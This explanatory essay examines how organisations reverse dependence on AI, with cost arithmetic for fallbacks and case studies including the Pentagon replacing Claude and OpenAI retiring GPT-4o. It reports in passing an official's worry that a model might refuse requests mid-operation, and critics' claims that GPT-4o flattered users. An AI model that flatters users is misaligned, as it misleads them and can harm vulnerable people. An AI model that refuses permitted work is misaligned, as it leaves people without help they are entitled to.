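Each of these remedies can deprive people of something they want. Apple launched its AI features in the US in October 2024 but withheld them from iPhones in the EU until the following spring, blaming the Digital Markets Act. Apple had an interest in making the law look bad, but its European customers still had to wait. A right to human review can also lead to worse decisions if the reviewer is less accurate than the AI.

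Compliance costs can strengthen the suppliers that the rules are meant to restrain. A £200,000-a-year legal team takes 20% of the revenue of a firm that earns £1 million, but 0.02% of the revenue of one that earns £1 billion. Researchers found that after the GDPR took effect in 2018, websites used about 15% fewer outside technology suppliers and the market for those suppliers became about 17% more concentrated. Lawmakers can reduce this problem by exempting small firms. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), for example, describes how the original FRONTIER Act set duties according to a developer's size.

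Other critics blame the regulators. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) argues that European authorities have stretched the GDPR into a "law of everything" and would read any new exemptions narrowly. If so, firms may avoid useful automation that the law allows. But narrower enforcement would weaken people's protection, because the SCHUFA ruling helps them only if regulators apply it to companies that would rather describe their scores as only advice.

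Some rights stay cheap to provide because few people use them, though low use may also make them seem pointless. If 5% of the insurer's claimants asked for a human decision, at two hours each, it would need four extra people and £160,000 a year, or less than £3 for each claim it receives. Those four would also keep up some practice in settling claims. If every claimant asked, the insurer would need 80 people and would gain little from having the AI.

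Low use doesn't prove that people are satisfied, either. In 2023 private insurers in America's Medicare programme refused 3.2 million requests to approve treatment in advance, some with the help of software. Patients and doctors appealed against only about 12% of these refusals, but about 82% of the appeals succeeded at least partly. People probably appeal when they have a strong case, so the other refusals were presumably sounder. But if even one in ten of those was wrong, about 280,000 wrongful refusals went uncontested.

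An automatic review would reach people who never ask for one. California's requirement that a clinician make such refusals is meant to do the same. If the insurer's AI refused 6,000 claims a year and a person had to decide each one afresh, the insurer would need eight reviewers, costing £320,000. That is twice the cost of reviewing the 5% who ask, but the reviewers would spend all their time on customers the AI had turned down.

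## How a dependence can be reversed

A customer who wins the right to leave an AI system still needs people, records and time to do the work another way. Suppose the insurer decides to have people handle its claims again. If it switched the AI off immediately, its ten remaining claims staff could settle only 30 of the 240 claims it receives each working day. A safer plan is to list what depends on the system, rebuild the staff's skill, run both arrangements side by side, move the least critical work first, and agree in advance when to pause or stop.

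### Withdrawing in stages

The list of what depends on the AI is usually longer than the contract suggests. The insurer's finance team may use the AI's estimates to decide how much money to set aside, and a repair firm may get its bookings from the AI. Computer logs record which programs call the AI, but not a contractor's use of it at home. The layers of lock-in described earlier are a useful checklist for finding such dependencies. Work by AI agents is harder to trace because, as Schieferdecker notes, their plans, stored context and discarded drafts are partly short-lived. The insurer may find a program but no record of why the agent wrote it that way. Switching the AI off for an hour at a quiet time will expose some dependencies missing from the list, but not a task that runs once a year.

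Staff need to recover their skill before the system is removed, and Lambiotte points out that this takes more practice the longer they have used AI. With the rates in Lambiotte's main example, an expert who has relied on AI for one unit of time needs about three units of practice to get back to 90% of full skill. After five units of reliance they need about nine, and after 20 about eleven. The practice needed therefore rises steeply at first and then levels off. An organisation that has just adopted a system avoids a lot of retraining by leaving early, while one that has used it for years loses little by taking a few more months to plan properly, unless its last experts are about to retire.

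Retraining often fails because managers compare the trainees with the AI. People who have just gone back to working without AI are slow and easily give up before they improve, which is why the threshold of return in Lambiotte's model is so low. The insurer would have to pay trainees to practise, and keep that time free when the backlog grows.

Next, staff settle a sample of claims that the AI also settles, without seeing its answers first. Otherwise, automation bias could make the two agree even if the staff haven't recovered their skill. When they disagree, a senior colleague has to work out which answer was right. At two hours a claim, 80 disagreements in a sample of 1,000 would take four 40-hour weeks to resolve. The sample may also miss rare problems. If one claim in 500 involves subsidence, 1,000 claims will include only about two, so the insurer should add some difficult old cases.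 Running both arrangements is expensive, which tempts managers to stop before they have learned much.

The insurer can then give people the least critical claims, such as stolen bicycles, while the AI keeps handling house fires. Mistakes do less harm there, and the existing ten staff can take one claim in eight without new recruits. But success with bicycle claims is little evidence that people can handle fire claims. An organisation can also stop partway, after moving most of its work back to people but leaving the most important decisions with the AI.

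The conditions for pausing a move away from AI should give early warning of trouble. Suppose the insurer moves half its claims, or 120 a day, from the AI to 30 people who can settle only 90 a day. The backlog grows by 30 claims a day, so a rule to pause when it reaches 2,100 would take effect only after 70 working days. A rule to pause after a week of steady growth would take effect after five. The insurer should also decide beforehand when it would resume the move, because a temporary return to the AI can easily become permanent. It also needs a condition for declaring the move complete, such as three months without the AI that include a major storm, and it should keep its AI contract until then.

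### What a fallback is worth

An organisation can also prepare for a withdrawal it may never make. Suppose a hospital group uses AI to read scans, but spends £0.4 million a year on keeping some radiologists in practice without it. If the group ever has to leave the system, leaving will cost £2 million with this fallback and £12 million without it. The fallback saves £10 million whenever the group has to leave, so it pays for itself if:

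yearly chance of having to leave × £10 million > £0.4 million

The fallback breaks even at a 4% chance. At 5% it saves an average of £0.5 million a year, which makes it worth keeping, but at 3% it saves only £0.3 million, which isn't enough.

Few managers could say whether the true figure was 3% or 5%. Suppliers raise prices or close, and governments can intervene without warning. The Irish Times' *Anthropic suspends latest AI models after US blocks access to foreigners* (2026) reports that Anthropic withdrew two of its most powerful models in June after a directive from the Trump administration. CBS News' *Anthropic says Trump administration lifted restrictions* reports that the administration later lifted the restrictions, ending a dispute that had lasted weeks. A gap of a few weeks costs much less than leaving for good, but customers didn't know at the start how long the gap would last.

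The formula also leaves out the benefits of a fallback in ordinary years. Radiologists who still read scans alone can catch the AI's errors and teach juniors, and the group can bargain harder with its supplier if it is able to leave. If these benefits are worth £0.15 million a year, the fallback is worth its cost even when the chance of having to leave is 3% a year. However, a manager who expects to stay for three years may still prefer to drop the fallback, since doing so would save £1.2 million and there is a 91% chance that the group won't have to leave in that time.

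Even a careful manager may drop a fallback that society would want to keep. Suppose a sudden exit without the radiologists would delay diagnoses and cost patients £5 million, which the group would not have to pay. At a 3% annual chance of such an exit, the fallback saves the group an average of £0.3 million a year and patients £0.15 million. Together, these savings exceed the fallback's annual cost of £0.4 million, but the group still gains £0.1 million a year by dropping it. A public subsidy slightly above that amount would change its decision, and so could a rule requiring the fallback.

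The private calculation is also too optimistic if every hospital group makes it. If they all use the same supplier and it fails, they will compete for the same few radiologists, as the 50 insurers would for claims staff, and leaving will cost each group more than £12 million. This risk doesn't justify keeping every fallback. If the chance of having to leave were 1%, the fallback in this example would save the group and its patients a total of only £0.15 million a year.

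### The Pentagon stops using Claude

The US government's attempt to stop using Anthropic's models is the largest recent case of an organisation giving up an AI supplier. Ma (2026), in *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'*, traces it to the American raid on Venezuela in January. Anthropic asked Palantir whether the military had used Claude in it. Anthropic called the question routine, but Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, wondered what would happen if the software failed or refused a request during the next raid. Claude was then the only AI model authorised for classified work.

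Talks over Anthropic's limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons then broke down. In late February, President Trump directed federal agencies to stop using the company's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth allowed six months to switch to another provider, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Bars Anthropic Products From Agencies, Contractors* (2026).

Installing a different model takes minutes, but the rest of the switch takes longer. In Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, the researcher and former Pentagon official Lauren Kahn explains that staff have to remove each connection to other software separately, and that any replacement must pass strict security reviews. Kahn also feared that automation bias would be slightly worse at first, because people would look for Claude's usual mistakes while the new model made different ones. The users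 who had adapted their work most closely to Claude would have the most to relearn.

In mid-March, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer said it would take more than a month even to start replacing the Anthropic tools in use in Iran (Bloomberg Government, *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says*, 2026). Hegseth's six-month deadline would have fallen on 27 August, but a memo of 6 March implied 2 September, and a second memo moved the date to 29 September (Breaking Defense, 2026).

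The March memo reversed the usual order of withdrawal. It told officials to prioritise systems that support critical missions, such as nuclear weapons and missile defence, according to a news report carried by LexisNexis. That makes sense if the supplier itself is the danger, as the Pentagon believed, but it is risky if the main danger is a botched replacement. To address this risk, the memo allowed exemptions for mission-critical work in "rare and extraordinary circumstances", according to Reuters' *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says* (2026). CBS News reports that only the department's chief information officer could grant one.

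Michael told reporters that about 90% of the classified work had moved by 10 September, and that the Maven targeting system had moved months earlier (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). On 11 October, Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, said the Pentagon had already replaced Anthropic's AI with no effect on operations (Stan, 2026, *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI*). Both men had reasons to call the move a success, and neither gave a cost.

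A judge barred the Trump administration from enforcing rules meant to cut Anthropic off from the federal government, ruling that they punished the company for protected speech, according to CBS News' *Judge rules Trump administration illegally punished AI firm Anthropic*. But the Pentagon had also designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under a second law, and a federal appeals court upheld that designation in September, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

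The Pentagon ended its dependence on one supplier without reducing its dependence on AI. It now uses models from OpenAI, Google and xAI, as well as freely available ones. Michael said relying on a single model would have been a mistake even without the dispute. One official told Vincent that staff must run every piece of work through AI at least once before bringing it in. Sankar said that planning 1,000 strikes in a day used to take 50 people two weeks and now takes one person four hours. With 40-hour weeks, that is a drop from 4,000 hours of work to four. If the figures are even roughly right, returning the planning to people would be far harder than changing the model was.

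Meta and Microsoft, two of Anthropic's biggest corporate customers, are also trying to cut their use of Claude, according to The Information's *Meta and Microsoft Work to Wean Staff Off Anthropic's Claude*. Both companies develop their own AI, so their employees may use just as much AI afterwards.

### Schleswig-Holstein leaves Microsoft Office

The German state of Schleswig-Holstein decided in April 2024 to replace Microsoft's office software on about 30,000 government computers. It wanted more control over its software and data, and lower licence fees. By October 2025, it had moved more than 40,000 mailboxes to open-source software, which anyone may inspect and modify. Moving the mailboxes took six months, and judges and police officers complained about problems with their email.

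By December 2025, nearly 80% of workplaces outside the tax administration had switched to the free office suite LibreOffice. The state expected to save more than €15 million in licence fees in 2026, against a one-off investment of €9 million that year. The remaining workplaces were harder to move because they used specialist programs that relied on Word or Excel. The state could switch most of its staff quite quickly, but it could not finish until those programs changed.

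Such a move can also be reversed. Munich transferred about 15,000 city computers to the free operating system Linux over roughly a decade, then voted in 2017 to return to Windows. Supporters of the return pointed to compatibility problems, while opponents blamed the way the city ran its IT. When the organisations around a city use Windows, using a different system causes daily difficulties, even after the city has paid to switch.

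### Companies that brought people back

Klarna's return to human customer service went less far than headlines suggested. The payments company began recruiting human agents about 15 months after announcing that its AI assistant did the work of 700. It had never stopped using human agents, many of them employed by outside contractors, and there were plenty of people it could hire. It didn't publish the cost. By late 2025, Klarna said the assistant was doing the work of 853 agents, so the company was relying on AI more than before, even though it had added people.

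Commonwealth Bank of Australia reversed its decision much sooner. In July 2025 it announced that it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing an AI system to answer calls. The bank said the system had reduced calls, but the workers' union said calls were rising and challenged the cuts. In August the bank apologised and let the employees keep their jobs. They still knew how to do the work, so the bank had little to rebuild. If it had waited a year, it might have had to recruit and train 45 new employees.

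### The US Navy and the stars

The US Naval Academy stopped requiring its students to learn celestial navigation in 1998, because satellite navigation was easier and far more accurate. It resumed teaching the subject in 2015, after the Navy became worried that an enemy could jam or hack the satellite system. The first students taught after it resumed had only about three hours of lessons.

The academy could restart quickly partly because the US Merchant Marine Academy had never stopped teaching celestial navigation. Merchant Marine students still needed it to pass a licensing exam, so there were teachers and up-to-date courses to draw on. The exam had preserved a fallback for the Navy, though no one had designed it for that purpose.

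This reversal took little effort because the Navy added a fallback and kept using satellites for everyday navigation. An officer with a sextant can find a ship's position to within a mile or two, which is enough to cross an ocean but not to guide a missile. Three hours of lessons won't make anyone an expert, so the fallback's value depends on how often officers practise at sea.

### Users who wanted GPT-4o back

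When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed an older model, GPT-4o, from ChatGPT. Many users protested. Some had built their work around the older model, and others valued its warm manner or described it as a friend. OpenAI restored it for paying customers within days. In January 2026 the company announced that it would remove GPT-4o again, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it on a given day. It did so on 13 February, despite petitions and more protests.

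Dependence on GPT-4o created opposition to removing it, because the most attached users had the most reason to fight for the model. People who might have benefited from its removal had little reason to campaign. Critics had said the model flattered its users, and some families blamed it for harm to vulnerable relatives. But a user's attachment doesn't prove that the model was bad for them, and OpenAI had its own reasons for wanting to maintain fewer models.

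The 0.1% figure also understates the resistance. Only paying customers could choose GPT-4o by then, and they had to select it from a menu. Among hundreds of millions of users, even 0.1% could be several hundred thousand people. OpenAI could overrule them because it controlled the product, but an elected government that wanted to withdraw a popular AI system would need the votes of the people who used it.

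### What makes a reversal easy or hard

| Case | Reason | Time | Cost | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon and Claude | Dispute over limits on use; reliance on one supplier | About seven months | No figure from officials | Reliance on AI from several suppliers |
| Schleswig-Holstein | Control and licence fees | About 20 months for most workplaces | €9 million in 2026, with €15 million saved on licences | Specialist programs tied to Microsoft |
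| Klarna | Poorer service | About 15 months before it recruited again | Not published | An AI assistant doing more work than before |
| US Naval Academy | Threats to satellite navigation | 17 years without the course | Not published; few teaching hours | Satellites for everyday navigation |
| GPT-4o | OpenAI's move to newer models | Six months from first removal to last | Not published | Use of newer chatbots |

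Reversal was easier where an alternative was ready. Commonwealth Bank still employed the people, the Navy could learn from another academy, and the Pentagon could buy comparable models from Anthropic's competitors. The deadline also helped the Pentagon, although it slipped by a month, because a single department could both order the change and pay for it.

Reversals were harder where other people's systems or habits also had to change. Schleswig-Holstein's staff could learn LibreOffice, but they couldn't rewrite every specialist program that depended on Word. Munich had to keep exchanging files with organisations that hadn't switched. OpenAI needed a second attempt because many customers didn't want the replacement.

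The cases also vary in how far people reversed the dependence. Changing supplier, adding a few human agents and teaching an old skill are each easier than doing without the technology. Nobody in these cases gave up AI, office software or satellite navigation altogether.

None of these cases reversed a society-wide dependence. Each organisation could draw on suppliers, workers or teachers elsewhere, because the rest of society hadn't lost them. If a whole country stopped training radiologists and later wanted them back, it would have to recruit them from abroad or train a new generation with whichever retired radiologists could still teach.
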